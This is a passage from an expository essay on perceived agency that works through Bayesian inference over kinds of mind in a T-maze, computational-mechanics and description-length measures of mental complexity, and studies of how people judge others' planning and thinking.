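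Burger and Jara-Ettinger tested this with short videos in the style of Heider and Simmel's 1944 animation, in which viewers readily see moving geometric shapes as characters with motives. Participants were asked to infer which representations were in an agent's mind. They made accurate inferences about the agent's mental capacities from a few seconds of video. Burger and Jara-Ettinger conclude that people can quickly infer a type of mind from how an agent interacts with the world and with others.

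That result is promising for any definition that starts from an observer's model of the target, because it suggests that observers can form such a model from very little behavior. It does not by itself explain ratings of agency and experience, because a person can correctly infer that a shape represents the location of a wall, for example, without judging how well the shape plans or whether it can feel pain. People's accuracy is also weak evidence that they compare whole models, since simple motion cues might lead to many of the same answers, as they did for beliefs in the food-truck task.

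In general, Bayesian model selection adds one level to the calculation for a known kind of mind. Let *M* be a kind of mind and θ a particular set of beliefs and desires that such a mind might have. Then

$$P(M\mid \text{behavior})\;\propto\; P(M)\,\sum_{\theta} P(\text{behavior}\mid \theta, M)\,P(\theta\mid M)$$

The sum is the **marginal likelihood**, the probability of the behavior given this kind of mind, averaged over everything it might believe or want. Baker and colleagues' model keeps *M* fixed and uses the terms inside the sum to infer beliefs and desires.

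The two levels affect each other. If the student in the food-truck scenario might be extremely short-sighted, turning back from the Lebanese truck is weaker evidence of disliking Lebanese food, because the student may not have been able to tell which truck it was. So an observer who is wrong about the kind of mind will often be wrong about its desires too.

### Five correct turns in the maze

In the T-shaped maze, for example, a light at the start shows which arm has the food. An observer knows that the creature in the maze is blind, forgetful or remembering, and gives each possibility a probability of one third. The creature then turns the correct way five times in a row.

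The blind and forgetful creatures both guess, so they turn correctly with probability 0.5 on each run, while the remembering creature turns correctly with probability 0.95. The five runs are independent, so the probability of five correct turns is 0.5⁵ = 0.03125 for each guesser and 0.95⁵ = 0.77378 for the remembering creature. All three want the food, so the calculation doesn't need to average over different desires.

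| Creature | Prior | Probability of five correct turns | Prior × probability | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 0.333 | 0.03125 | 0.01042 | 0.037 |
| Forgetful | 0.333 | 0.03125 | 0.01042 | 0.037 |
| Remembering | 0.333 | 0.77378 | 0.25793 | 0.925 |

The last column is each product divided by their total, 0.27876. This gives 0.25793 / 0.27876 = 0.925 for the remembering creature and 0.01042 / 0.27876 = 0.037 for each of the others. The blind and forgetful creatures stay tied because they behave identically at the junction.

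The observer becomes confident quickly. The probability of the remembering creature rises from 0.33 to 0.49 after one correct turn, and then to 0.64, 0.77, 0.87 and 0.93 with further correct turns. Each correct turn multiplies its odds against either guesser by 0.95 / 0.5 = 1.9. A wrong turn is much stronger evidence against it, because it divides those odds by ten (0.5 / 0.05). After four correct turns and one wrong one, the probability of the remembering creature is only 0.39, though it is still the most likely of the three.

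These numbers depend on the observer's starting assumptions, so two people can watch the same robot, reason equally well and still disagree about its mind. If the observer expected a remembering creature to be right only 70% of the time, five correct turns would bring the probability of memory to 0.73. An observer who accepted the 95% figure but gave memory a starting probability of only 0.1, perhaps because the creature looked like a toy, would also end up at 0.73.

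The observer could get something like a rating by taking a quantity that a definition assigns to each creature and averaging it using these probabilities. The remembering creature carries one bit to the junction and the others carry none, so expected memory rises from 0.33 bits to 0.93. The forgetful and remembering creatures each receive one bit from the light and the blind one receives none, so expected sensory information rises from 0.67 bits to 0.96. Both rise because a creature that acts on the light must have seen it. This suggests that perceived agency and perceived experience could also correlate across targets because the same behavior is often evidence for both.

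### Where the candidates come from

The observer in the maze was given a list of three creatures, and the choice of list affects the answer. Suppose we add the planning creature, which also turns correctly 95% of the time, and give all four equal prior probabilities. After five correct turns, the remembering and planning creatures each have a probability of 0.481, and the two guessers have 0.019 each. The remembering creature's probability has almost halved, although the observer has seen nothing new. The probability that the creature carries the side to the junction in some way has risen from 0.925 to 0.961, because half of the entries now have that ability rather than a third. Equal prior probabilities are therefore not a neutral choice, and it would be better to decide first how likely memory is and then divide that probability among the creatures that have it.

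Real observers have no such list, and theories of mindreading (inferring other people's mental states) differ on what observers start from. *The intentional stance as structure learning* (2015) describes two approaches. In one, associated with "theory theory", the observer compares actions with the plans a rational agent would make. In the other, associated with "simulation theory", the observer reuses the processes behind their own actions. An observer who starts from their own mind might understand a colleague well and a frog poorly, since most of the candidates would be variations on a human mind.

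Another option is to assemble a model from parts as the need arises. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, built a system that does this for questions about what characters believe or want. A character who can see everything may need only a goal. One with a limited view also needs observations and beliefs, and one who reasons about someone else needs beliefs about that person's beliefs. A large language model proposes an initial set of these variables, suggests a few possible values for each, and estimates the probabilities that link them. The system then tries adding further variables, and keeps the best addition if it raises this score:

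$$U(M,q) = -H(q) - \alpha\,|M|$$

*H*(*q*) is the remaining uncertainty about the answer to the question, |*M*| is the number of mental variables in the model, and α is the penalty for each one. Suppose a question has two possible answers and a model with only a goal leaves them equally likely, which is one bit of uncertainty. If adding the character's belief makes one answer 90% likely, the uncertainty drops to 0.47 bits, so the system keeps the belief if α is less than 0.53. If no further addition helps and the score is still too low, the system goes one step further back in the story and tries again.

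This avoids having to write down every possible mind in advance, which is useful for a robot that has to deal with many kinds of situation. As an account of how people judge kinds of mind, it has two problems. First, the score rewards certainty about the answer, and a model can be certain and wrong. Second, the model includes a character's beliefs only if the question requires them. To explain why someone fetches an umbrella that is in plain sight, the model may need only a goal, but nobody would conclude that this person has no beliefs.

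The candidates should also include targets with no relevant mental states. In *The Detection of Automatic Behavior in Other People*, Ullman and Bass note that standard theories explain behavior by attributing mental states, which leaves out people who seem to be acting from a script, with no goals or beliefs to infer. The paper's two studies, with 4,528 participants in total, examine how people detect such automatic behavior.

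The candidates for the maze should also include a scripted creature. Suppose it turns left every time, while the food is on the left, right, right, left and right. An observer who records only whether each turn is correct sees two correct turns out of five and concludes that the creature is guessing. Recording the directions would show five left turns in a row, which a guesser would produce only one time in 32, and an observer who had considered a left-turning creature would recognize it immediately.

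### When the true mind isn't on the list

Because the probabilities of the candidates always add up to one, the least bad candidate can end up with a probability near one even if none is right, and more evidence can make an observer more confident in the wrong one. Suppose the creature never sees the light, but can smell the food from the junction and turns correctly 95% of the time. An observer with the original three candidates will predict its turns very well but wrongly conclude that it remembers a light, with 92.5% confidence after five correct turns and 99.7% after ten.

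The observer makes the opposite mistake with a creature that remembers the light perfectly but always turns the wrong way, perhaps because it is avoiding the food. After five wrong turns, the observer puts the probability that the creature remembers the light at one in 200,000 and divides the rest equally between blind and forgetful.

The observer can detect this second mistake by checking how probable the behaviour is under the winning candidate. After 20 wrong turns out of 20, guessing is still the best explanation on the list, but a guesser would do this only about once in a million tries. The posterior doesn't show this poor fit, because it only compares the candidates with one another. A check like this would not identify the creature that smells the food, because a creature that remembers would make the same turns.

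It also helps to include a vague candidate that could behave in many ways. Imagine a "habitual" creature with a fixed probability of turning correctly, where the observer has no idea what that probability is and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Averaging over those values, the probability of five wrong turns in a row is

$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^5\,dp = \frac{1}{6}$$

That is more than five times the guesser's 1/32, so habit becomes the leading explanation for the creature that always turns the wrong way. The observer still doesn't know why the creature behaves like that, but no longer thinks it is guessing.

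### How Bayesian selection penalizes flexibility

An observer who judged each candidate by its best setting would tend to favour vague candidates, because they can fit almost anything. After five correct turns, the habitual creature's best setting is a 100% chance of turning correctly. This fits the turns better than the remembering creature's 95%, so the observer would choose the habitual creature.

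Bayesian selection uses the average over all the settings, which by symmetry is again 1/6, or 0.167. The remembering creature's 0.774 is 4.6 times as large. Each candidate's probabilities for the 32 possible sequences of five correct or wrong turns must add up to one. Most of the remembering creature's probability is on the sequence that happened, whereas much of the habitual creature's is spread over other sequences. Statisticians call this effect the Bayesian Occam's razor. It needs no separate rule favoring simplicity, and it counts against a flexible candidate only when a more specific one predicted the behavior.

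The penalty applies to flexible predictions, not to complicated machinery. A creature with 100 memory states that uses only two of them in the maze could behave exactly like the remembering creature. Any sequence of turns would then be as probable for one as for the other, so no number of turns would favor the simpler creature. If observers assume the smaller memory, that preference must come from their priors. This is a serious problem for defining agency as complexity, because an observer's estimate of a mind's complexity may rest largely on assumptions that the behavior never tests.

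### Rejecting every candidate

Gurney and Marsella (2026), in *The Theory of Mind Utility*, describe a different way of choosing, in which an observer can reject all the candidates. They mainly study how people infer what someone believes from what that person has come across. In their example, Sam sees a sealed bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". Sam should expect chocolate, unless a trusted friend has already told Sam that the bag contains popcorn and the label is wrong. To infer Sam's belief correctly, an observer has to track what Sam learned, in what order and from whom.

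The observer's model assigns each target an information history (the ordered record of what the target has been exposed to), a time at which the description applies, and a whole-number sophistication level, which limits how far the target can reason about other people's reasoning. The observer can follow a chain of "she thinks that he thinks" only as far as the observer's own level or the level attributed to the target, whichever is lower.

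To explain some behavior, the observer generates a possible set of beliefs for the target, gives it a fit score *f* between 0 and 1, and repeats this until confidence is high enough or the attempts run out. Gurney and Marsella's example of a confidence measure is

$$C = 1 - (1-f_1)(1-f_2)\cdots(1-f_n)$$

If confidence passes an upper threshold, the observer stops and accepts the best candidate so far. If the attempts run out first, the observer accepts the best candidate if confidence has reached a lower threshold, and otherwise rejects it. After a rejection, the observer puts less weight on the relationships that the failed explanation relied on, such as the assumption that Sam trusts this friend. This effect, called a "residue", fades over time but never disappears completely.

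This naturally represents the experience of watching someone and being unable to make sense of them, which a posterior over a fixed list can't express. But the confidence measure discards information that Bayes' rule keeps. Two candidates with fit scores of 0.6 each give a confidence of 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84, even if they are incompatible. Gurney and Marsella acknowledge that high confidence means the behavior is intelligible, and that the returned candidate may not be the only good one. A Bayesian observer would detect the tie, because it would give two equally good candidates equal probability.

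Several poor candidates can also combine to give high confidence. Five attempts that each score 0.2 produce a confidence of 0.67, which could be enough for acceptance. The limit on attempts reduces this effect somewhat. Gurney and Marsella set that limit equal to the observer's sophistication level, so an observer who can follow only two levels of "she thinks that he thinks" also gets only two attempts at an explanation. It isn't obvious why the two limits should be equal.

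Gurney and Marsella contrast their approach with Bayesian models, which they say generally take beliefs as given. This is only partly fair to Baker and colleagues' food-truck model, in which a student forms beliefs from a prior and from what comes into view. But that model does not include testimony or differences in the credibility of sources. Gurney and Marsella suggest that the two approaches could work together, with their method supplying the beliefs and a Bayesian model inferring the goals. So far, they have written a program to show that their definitions are consistent, but have not compared the theory with people's judgments.

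The information history distinguishes only some kinds of mind. The blind creature's history in the maze contains no light, so the observer can't credit it with knowing what the light showed. But the forgetful and remembering creatures have both been exposed to the light, so they would have the same history. Their sophistication levels needn't differ either, since neither has to reason about anyone else's thoughts. The observer could attribute a belief about the food to only one of them, but nothing in the description of the two creatures would explain the difference. Gurney and Marsella deliberately leave the workings of memory out of their theory, but a definition of agency as the complexity of what a mind represents has to include them.

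## Agency as the complexity of what a mind represents

If agency is the complexity of what a mind represents and computes, the remembering creature in the maze has more of it than the forgetful one, because when it reaches the junction, it still remembers which side the light was on. How much more depends on whether we count memory states, the information needed to predict the creature's behavior, its levels of belief about other minds, or the length of a full description of it. These measures can rank the same creatures differently. None of them measures how much computation a creature does in planning what to choose.

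### Memory states

The simplest measure is the number of memory states in the agent model. Its base-2 logarithm gives the size of the memory in bits. The blind and forgetful creatures have one memory state each, or zero bits, and the remembering creature has two, or one bit. If the maze had eight arms, the remembering creature would need eight states, or three bits.

*How Quantum Agents Can Change Which Strategies Are More Complex* (Kechrimparis, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent in a way that suits this measure. Like Shannon's machines, the agent has a finite memory, and an encoding function assigns every possible history of stimuli and actions to one of its memory states. In the paper's example, an agent watches a coin and says after each flip whether the result matches the one from two flips earlier. It has to remember the last two results, which takes four memory states,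 or two bits, and it will do worse with only one bit.

This measure counts memory that makes no difference, so the creature that has 100 memory states but uses only two gets 6.6 bits. The measure also leaves out anything that never changes. The planning creature's map is the same on every run, so the map adds no memory states and the planning creature gets one bit, the same as the remembering creature.

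### Statistical complexity

Another approach is to measure how much of the past matters for what the creature does next. *Unsupervised Learning in Complex Systems* (2023) traces this idea to work by Crutchfield and Young in 1989. Two possible pasts belong to the same **causal state** if they give the same probabilities for everything that might follow. The **statistical complexity** of the process is the entropy, in bits, of the fractions of time it spends in each causal state.

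*Computational Mechanics*, a paper on the theory behind this measure, proves that the causal states give the smallest model that still predicts accurately. Barnett and Crutchfield (2014), in *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes*, calculate the measure for several sequences of 0s and 1s. Their results apply equally well to left and right turns:

| How the creature turns | Causal states | Statistical complexity |
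|---|---|---|
| Always left | 1 | 0 bits |
| At random | 1 | 0 bits |
| At random, but never left twice in a row | 2 | 0.918 bits |
| Left and right alternately | 2 | 1 bit |

The random creature gets zero because its past turns don't help predict the next one. *Thermodynamic Depth of Causal States* requires any measure of complexity to be low for both simple and random processes. This property is also useful in a definition of agency, since few people would think a coin has a rich mind just because its flips are unpredictable.

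Barnett and Crutchfield's main contribution is to extend the measure to systems that respond to inputs. Their version groups two pasts together if both give the same probabilities for future outputs, whatever inputs arrive. One of their examples is a device that outputs the input it received one step earlier, much as the remembering creature turns toward the light it saw earlier. If the inputs are fair coin flips, the device stores one bit.

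But the result depends on the inputs. If the food were on the left nine times out of ten, the remembering creature's statistical complexity would fall to 0.47 bits, although the creature would be the same. We can avoid this by taking the highest value over all possible inputs, which is again one bit. This maximum is a better basis for judging a kind of mind, because people don't normally think that an animal becomes less capable when its surroundings become more predictable.

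Statistical complexity can also exceed the information that shows up in behavior. The remembering creature turns correctly 95% of the time, so knowing where the light was removes only 0.71 bits of uncertainty about its turn. The creature must still store a full bit. The gap is larger for the creature that never turns left twice in a row. Its past and future turns share only 0.25 bits of information, while its statistical complexity is 0.918 bits.

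This measure can mislead. A 12-hour clock that displays hours and minutes goes through 720 positions, each of which determines everything it will display later. Its statistical complexity is 9.5 bits, compared with three bits for the remembering creature in a maze with eight arms.

### Beliefs about other minds

A mind can also be complex because it represents other minds. The natural measure of this complexity is how deeply these representations are nested. A target with no beliefs about other minds has level zero, one with beliefs about someone's thoughts or choices has level one, and so on. Gurney and Marsella's sophistication level is one such measure.

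*Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Ali, who starts at level zero, choosing a bar after work by weighing its quality against the walk. Zoe wants to meet Ali but doesn't know which bar he will choose, so she has to think about how he chooses, which puts her at level one. If Ali also starts looking for Zoe, she can reach level two by considering what he thinks she will do.

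The number of bits each level adds depends on whether the inner belief can be false. In the "Smarties" task, an experimenter shows a child that a candy box contains a pencil, then asks what a friend waiting outside will expect to find. Suppose the only possibilities are candy and a pencil. A child who understands that the friend may be wrong has to represent the contents and the friend's belief separately, which makes four combinations, or two bits. A child who assumes that the friend knows the truth needs only one bit, because the friend's belief always matches the contents. Three-year-olds systematically predict that the friend will expect a pencil.

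Depth alone can't define agency. It can't distinguish the four maze creatures, which are all at level zero. It could also rank a child playing hide-and-seek, who needs at least one level of beliefs about other minds, above a sailor planning to cross an ocean alone, who may need none.

### Description length

The measure with the widest scope is the length of the shortest description from which someone could reconstruct the whole agent model. It includes the planning creature's map, which the memory count leaves out, and any beliefs about other minds. In symbols, the description length of a model *m* in a language *L* is

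$$K_L(m) = \min\{\,\text{length}(p) : p \text{ describes } m \text{ in } L\,\}$$

The *L* matters a great deal. Suppose one creature in the eight-armed maze has learned an arbitrary response to each light, such as going to arm 5 when it sees light 2. Another plans its route on a map. A language of simple if-then rules needs eight lines for the first creature's responses and perhaps 30 for the second creature's method of searching the map. Now take a language that also has a word for "choose the action that best serves the goal". The first creature still needs eight lines, but the second needs only one. The planner has the longer description in one language and the shorter description in the other. (The map itself would have to be written out in both.)

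This dependence has a limit. Anyone using the first language could define the missing word once, at a cost of about 30 lines, and then use it freely. In general, for any two general-purpose languages *A* and *B*, there is a constant *c* such that

$$|K_A(m) - K_B(m)| \le c$$

for every model *m*. The constant is roughly the length of a program that translates one language into the other. For a mind whose description runs to millions of lines, 30 lines hardly matter. For a creature described in eight lines, the constant is larger than the whole description, and the choice of language can decide which creature comes out as more complex.

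### The observer's own language

No language is neutral, but perceived agency is an observer's judgment, so there is a case for using the language the observer thinks in. Chandra and colleagues suggest that this language might be the observer's theory of mind, or general understanding of how minds work. They propose that a theory of mind is like a specialized programming language, and that thinking about a particular situation is like writing a program in it.

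Their example is memo, a real language that they and other cognitive scientists use to build models of how people reason about one another. It has words such as "knows", "wants", "thinks" and "chooses". Ali's choice of bar takes one line:

`Ali: chooses(b in Bars, wpp=exp(quality(b) - distance(b)))`

"wpp" stands for "with probability proportional to", so Ali usually goes to the bar with the best balance of quality and distance. The programmer models Zoe's search by putting this line inside a "thinks" statement that belongs to Zoe.

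Programs in memo are short because the language already includes rules for choosing actions and updating beliefs. Chandra and colleagues combine memo with a physics simulator to model someone who sees an agent jump and infers a hidden wall. They say such models typically take thousands of lines because programmers have to write both the physics and the reasoning in a general-purpose language.

The memo compiler rejects models in which an agent's choice depends on something the agent doesn't know. For example, if a programmer carelessly writes that Zoe chooses whichever bar Ali is in, although she doesn't know where he is, the program won't compile. WebPPL, a probabilistic language with no built-in notion of who knows what, runs the equivalent program and gives a nearly 100% chance that they meet.

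These rules formalize the observer's theory, not how Zoe's mind works, so a short memo program for Zoe is not evidence that her mind is simple. Chandra and colleagues illustrate this with "memo-junior", a version without "thinks" and "observes". It can represent what people know and want but not what they falsely believe, so in the Smarties task it gives the three-year-old's answer, even though the friend waiting outside has the same mind whichever version the observer uses.

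The proposal requires abilities to add complexity, but they may not if we measure complexity by the length of a description in the observer's language. The language makes familiar kinds of mind easy to describe. Planning takes one word in memo, so a rational planner can have a shorter description than a creature with a long list of odd habits. If the language also assumes good memory by default, describing a forgetful creature takes an extra line, and removing an ability makes the description longer. In these cases, a rule that gives higher agency to longer descriptions would rank the creature with odd habits above the planner, and the forgetful creature above one with good memory.

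False beliefs cause a related problem. If Zoe knows where Ali is, the programmer can write this with a single "knows" statement, but a mistaken belief needs a longer "thinks" statement. Being wrong about Ali doesn't make Zoe more of an agent, so the measure should apply to the kind of mind she has, including her capacity to be wrong, rather than to her current beliefs.

We can still use the observer's language to decide which mental states the observer can attribute. Someone reasoning in memo-junior cannot think of a target as understanding another person's mistake. We can then count the mental distinctions in the observer's model instead of the words needed to write it down. A full version of this approach would require knowing each observer's language. Chandra and colleagues don't claim that memo is a perfect model of an adult's theory of mind, and they leave open whether memory, attention,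 hunger and pain belong in that theory.

Description length is more naturally used to explain which model an observer adopts. Hallgren (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance*, argues that attributing a feature such as memory to something is a form of compression, in which a longer model is accepted in exchange for better predictions. Someone who thinks that a maze creature guesses needs one bit to record each turn, or five bits for five turns. Someone who thinks that it remembers the light and is right 95% of the time needs only 0.37 bits to record five correct turns. Attributing memory therefore shortens the total description if it adds less than 4.63 bits to the model of the creature.

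Hallgren gives the example of a slime mold, a single-celled organism that spreads through a maze, withdraws from dead ends, and settles on the shortest path to food. A control theorist can model it with feedback and no memory beyond its current state, while a developmental biologist sees many parts pursuing local goals. The two would calculate different amounts of agency for the same organism, which is acceptable in a definition of perceived agency.

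### A ladder of perceived agency

If people see more agency where they attribute richer mental states, we can order experiments on perceived minds so that the behavior in each one requires the observer to attribute something beyond what the previous one required.

1. **A goal.** Gao, Baker and colleagues, in *The Cognitive Architecture of Perceived Animacy*, model how people notice a "wolf" chasing a "sheep" among other moving objects. Any object might be chasing any other, which gives 20 possible pairs among five objects and 90 among ten. Their model observer looks for goal-directed movement across the whole scene at once, then selects candidates and infers their intentions. The model includes limits on memory and attention, but these belong to the observer. The wolf needs only a goal and some way of detecting the sheep.

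2. **A preference the observer doesn't share.** In an experiment that Chandra and colleagues describe, an adult shows disgust at crackers and pleasure at raw broccoli. Children who preferred the crackers themselves still gave the adult broccoli. They had to represent a desire that differed from their own.

3. **A belief that may be false.** The food-truck student's detour makes sense only if the student might believe, perhaps wrongly, that a better truck is around the corner.

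4. **A belief about another mind.** To explain why Zoe walks to a bar near Ali's office, the observer has to attribute to her a model of how Ali chooses.

Child development gives some support to this order, because children understand that other people have different desires before they understand that others can have false beliefs. Chandra and colleagues note that memo-junior can represent the broccoli task but not the Smarties task.

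The evidence that agency itself increases from rung to rung is less direct. These experiments tested whether people could detect a chase, infer a preference or work out a belief, but participants did not rate the target's agency. The Mind Survey does link agency to what a mind represents, because memory and the ability to recognize other people's emotions, which requires representing another mind, both fell mainly under its Agency factor. A direct test would have people rate the agency of targets from all four rungs that were equally successful at reaching their goals. Without that control, a higher rating might reflect only greater success.

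### Encyclopedias and noise

An encyclopedia stores far more information than any of the maze creatures, but it does nothing. Describing a one-gigabyte encyclopedia takes up to eight billion bits. A definition of agency based on stored content or description length would therefore implausibly give the encyclopedia more agency than a mouse.

Noise creates a similar difficulty. Suppose a creature passes through a million different places, and chance at birth fixed whether it turns left or right in each. Its responses follow no pattern, so the shortest description of them is a list of a million turns. The description is long, but we would not recognize the creature as having a rich mind.

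Statistical complexity handles some of these cases well. The creature with random responses reacts only to the place it is in, so its past doesn't matter and it gets zero bits. The encyclopedia also gets zero, even an electronic one that returns an article on request, because the same request always produces the same article. This assumes its history starts after someone has written the text. If the history includes the writing, the text is information from the past that affects later output, and the encyclopedia's complexity becomes enormous. Similarly, the planning creature's map adds nothing if the creature has always had it, but counts as memory if the creature learned it by exploring.

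Noise can also increase statistical complexity. Barnett and Crutchfield describe a device with two hidden conditions, A and B. In A, it copies its input and then either stays in A or moves to B, with equal probability. In B, it either copies its input and stays there or reverses its input and moves back to A, again with equal probability. After a reversal, the device must be in A. After one copy following the reversal, the probability that it is in B is 1/2. After two copies, it is 2/3, and after three, it is 3/4. Each further copy changes the prediction, so there are infinitely many causal states. The statistical complexity is about 2.71 bits, although the device has only one bit of memory.

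The table compares these cases, with each history starting after any writing or wiring is complete.

| Target | Memory states, in bits | Statistical complexity, in bits | Shortest description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remembering creature | 1 | 1 | Short |
| Creature using two of its 100 memory states | 6.6 | 1 | Short |
| Creature with a million random responses | 0 | 0 | About a million bits |
| Barnett and Crutchfield's noisy device | 1 | 2.71 | Short |
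| Encyclopedia | 0 | 0 | Up to eight billion bits |
| One-terabyte backup disk that nobody can read | 8 trillion | 0 | Short, if it starts out blank |

The disk is a more serious problem than the encyclopedia for anyone who counts memory states, because its contents change with what happens to it. It records a great deal about the past, but none of that information affects what it does.

### Counting only what guides action

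The best fix is to count only representations that guide action. The count is the number of memory states left in the observer's agent model after merging any two that would lead the target to respond with the same probabilities to every possible sequence of future signals.

Suppose a creature in the eight-armed maze remembers which arm had the light and which of four colors the walls were. It has 32 memory states, or five bits. If the color never affects what it does, the 32 states merge into eight, or three bits. The same merging reduces the creature with 100 memory states to one bit and the backup disk to zero. The noisy device keeps its one bit because its two hidden conditions produce different responses.

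Kechrimparis and colleagues similarly define a strategy's complexity as the least memory any agent would need to carry it out. However, they require the agent's memory to be determined by the history of stimuli and actions, so the noisy device would need 2.71 bits. Merging the states in the observer's model seems better suited to perceived agency, because an observer who thinks the device has two hidden conditions has no reason to attribute infinitely many to it.

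The "least memory" also depends on the kind of memory available. *Using quantum theory to reduce the complexity of input-output processes* (2016) points out that even the best classical model may store unnecessary information. Kechrimparis and colleagues show that, of two strategies, the one that needs more classical memory can need less quantum memory. Ordinary observers presumably don't have quantum memory in mind when they think about a frog, but the result means that a strategy's complexity always depends on the type of machine assumed.

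Some evidence suggests that people pay special attention to beliefs that guide action. *Belief Attribution as Mental Explanation* (2025) had participants watch an agent collect keys from boxes to reach a goal, then rank statements about what the agent believed was in the boxes. It compared three possible influences on the rankings: how accurate each statement was, how informative it was, and how relevant the belief was as a cause of the agent's actions. Accuracy and informativeness together did reasonably well, but causal relevance was the best single predictor. This supports the repair only indirectly, because participants ranked beliefs and did not judge agency.

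A strict version of the repaired measure gives zero agency to someone who is fully conscious but cannot move or communicate, because none of this person's memory affects movement. We could avoid this by counting mental actions, such as doing a sum, or by asking what the person would do if able to move. Ratings of such a person would be a useful test of the two measures, because total memory predicts high agency and the strict version predicts almost none.

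The clock still has 9.5 bits, since each position leads to a different display. We can exclude the clock by counting only information that came in through the target's senses, because nothing in the room changes what the clock does next. That would not exclude a tape recorder, which takes in and stores an hour of speech, and whose output depends on every bit of the recording. To exclude the tape recorder, the definition would have to include goals, because playing back the tape serves no goal of the recorder's own.

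## Agency as planning towards goals

Counting memory states cannot distinguish the creature that remembers in the maze from the one that plans. If observers see more agency in a creature that plans, a definition based on complexity also needs a measure of planning. A rival view is that a target is an agent to the extent that it pursues goals, however simple its workings. The two views differ on a thermostat, which seems to have a goal but does no planning.

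### Planning cost

Planning cost is the amount of computation a mind does to reach a choice. A simple way to plan is to consider every possible sequence of actions and pick the best. With *b* actions available at each step and a plan of *d* steps, this exhaustive search examines

$$b^d$$

sequences. Two actions and ten steps give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sequences, and each further step doubles the number. Uncertainty adds to the cost. If each action can turn out in two ways, and the target will see which, every step has four possibilities and there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 futures to consider.

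The amount of computation that planning takes also depends on how the target searches. Suppose a walker on a map with 20 places chooses between two directions at each step and wants the best 30-step route. Exhaustive search would examine more than a billion sequences. But many of these sequences reach the same place at the same step, and the best continuation from there is the same for all of them. A walker who works backward from the last step, finding the best direction from each place at each step, needs 20 × 2 × 30 = 1,200 evaluations.

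Chess programs save work in another way, by skipping lines of play that cannot change the decision. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so looking four moves ahead means examining 35⁴, or about 1.5 million, lines. With alpha-beta pruning, a standard technique for skipping lines, a program may examine as few as 2,449 and still find an equally good move.

Such shortcuts make the amount of computation used for planning a poor measure of agency. If two programs choose the same move, one after examining 1.5 million lines of play and the other after 2,449, the first has done more computation, but hardly anyone would call it more of an agent. A better measure would be how far ahead a target could plan with the computation it has. By examining 1.5 million lines, the program that prunes could look about seven moves ahead instead of four.

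### Why complexity classes cannot score a mind

Computer scientists classify problems by how hard they are to solve, and one could try to use the same classes for minds. PSPACE, for example, contains every yes-or-no problem that a program can solve using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, however long it takes. Many planning problems are in PSPACE, including Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides cars around a crowded grid to get a red car to the exit. Generalized to boards of any size, Rush Hour is PSPACE-complete, meaning that it is as hard as any problem in PSPACE.

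This describes how the difficulty of the hardest boards grows with board size, not how hard any particular board is. The ordinary game has a 6-by-6 grid, so someone could in principle work out every position in advance and store the answers. Even a huge board is easy if nothing blocks the red car. PSPACE also contains very easy problems, such as checking whether a sum is correct, so solving a problem in PSPACE isn't necessarily impressive.

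More importantly, the complexity class is a property of the puzzle, and two people can solve the same puzzle very differently. One may search for a minute while the other remembers the answer from last week. Scoring their minds requires describing the procedure each person used. An observer could attribute to someone a procedure whose running time grows in a certain way with the size of the puzzle, but seeing the person solve only a few small puzzles gives little evidence about that growth.

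### Judging how much someone is thinking

The amount of computation that planning takes can explain perceived agency only if observers have some idea of how much computation other minds do. In *Thinking about Thinking as Rational Computation*, Berke, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2023) tested whether they do. Participants watched videos of Rush Hour puzzles that an unseen character called Alex was solving. Each video showed a motionless board for a while, then the words "Got it!" and the shortest solution. Participants had to judge what Alex had been doing from the puzzle and the length of the pause.

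Berke and colleagues assume that people expect others to think efficiently. In their model, Alex starts from the goal of moving the red car out and sets a subgoal for each car in the way. To decide what to think about first, Alex estimates the cost of each move *m*:

$$E[C(m)] = 1 + \sum_{k} E[C(k)] + \text{blocks}(m)$$

The 1 is for the move itself. The sum covers every blockage *k* that Alex has to clear first, and each blockage adds the difficulty of the easiest move that would clear it. The last term adds 1 if the car would end up in the way of a later move in the plan.

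On one of their boards, green, pink and light blue cars block the red one, and a dark blue car blocks the light blue one. Suppose the green, pink and dark blue cars can move freely and no car ends up in another's way. Each of those three takes one move. The light blue car takes two, counting the dark blue car's move, and the red car takes 1 + 1 + 1 + 2 = 5. At the model's average of 1.8 seconds per move, Alex should need about nine seconds. A pause of 30 seconds would suggest that Alex was daydreaming, and one of two seconds that Alex remembered the answer.

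In the first experiment, 120 people judged how much of each pause Alex had spent daydreaming. In the second, another 120 people, who knew that Alex had solved all the puzzles before, judged how much of the solution Alex had remembered. Each experiment paired each of 12 puzzles with three pauses, making 36 videos, and 40 people judged each video. Berke and colleagues compared their model with one in which Alex searches without regard to effort and another that uses only the number of moves in the solution. The table gives each model's correlation with people's average judgments.

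| Model | Daydreaming | Remembering |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient thinking | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Search without regard to effort | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Number of moves in the solution | 0.67 | 0.23 |

The model based on the number of moves predicted judgments worst, even though the researchers fitted it directly to participants' answers. This is good evidence that people consider how much thinking a puzzle requires. The evidence that they expect efficient thinking is weaker, because the model that searched indiscriminately also did well. Participants also got some help from two warm-up videos, which showed how fast Alex normally thought.

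Berke and colleagues later developed this approach into Bayesian Inverse Reasoning, in which observers use Bayes' rule to infer the computation that produced a behavior. In *People Reconstruct Others’ Cognitive Processes by Representing Their Minds as Computational Systems*, they report six experiments. The first four found that people make graded inferences about what others are thinking about, how fast they reason, whether they recalled something and whether they were distracted. The fifth found that people estimate how demanding a problem is by thinking it through themselves. The sixth found that people use these estimates in a way that leaves their judgments of others unbiased, even if they themselves think slowly.

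So observers can track computation, but none of these judgments is a rating of agency. If Alex spends a minute on an easy puzzle without daydreaming, people may well conclude that Alex is slow.

### Plans and habits

Habits are stored responses, so they need much less computation than plans, but they are slow to change. A planner can use new information immediately. An experiment by Adams shows the difference. Rats learned to press a lever for food, and Adams then paired the food with illness while the lever was absent. When the lever came back, moderately trained rats left it alone, but extensively trained rats kept pressing.

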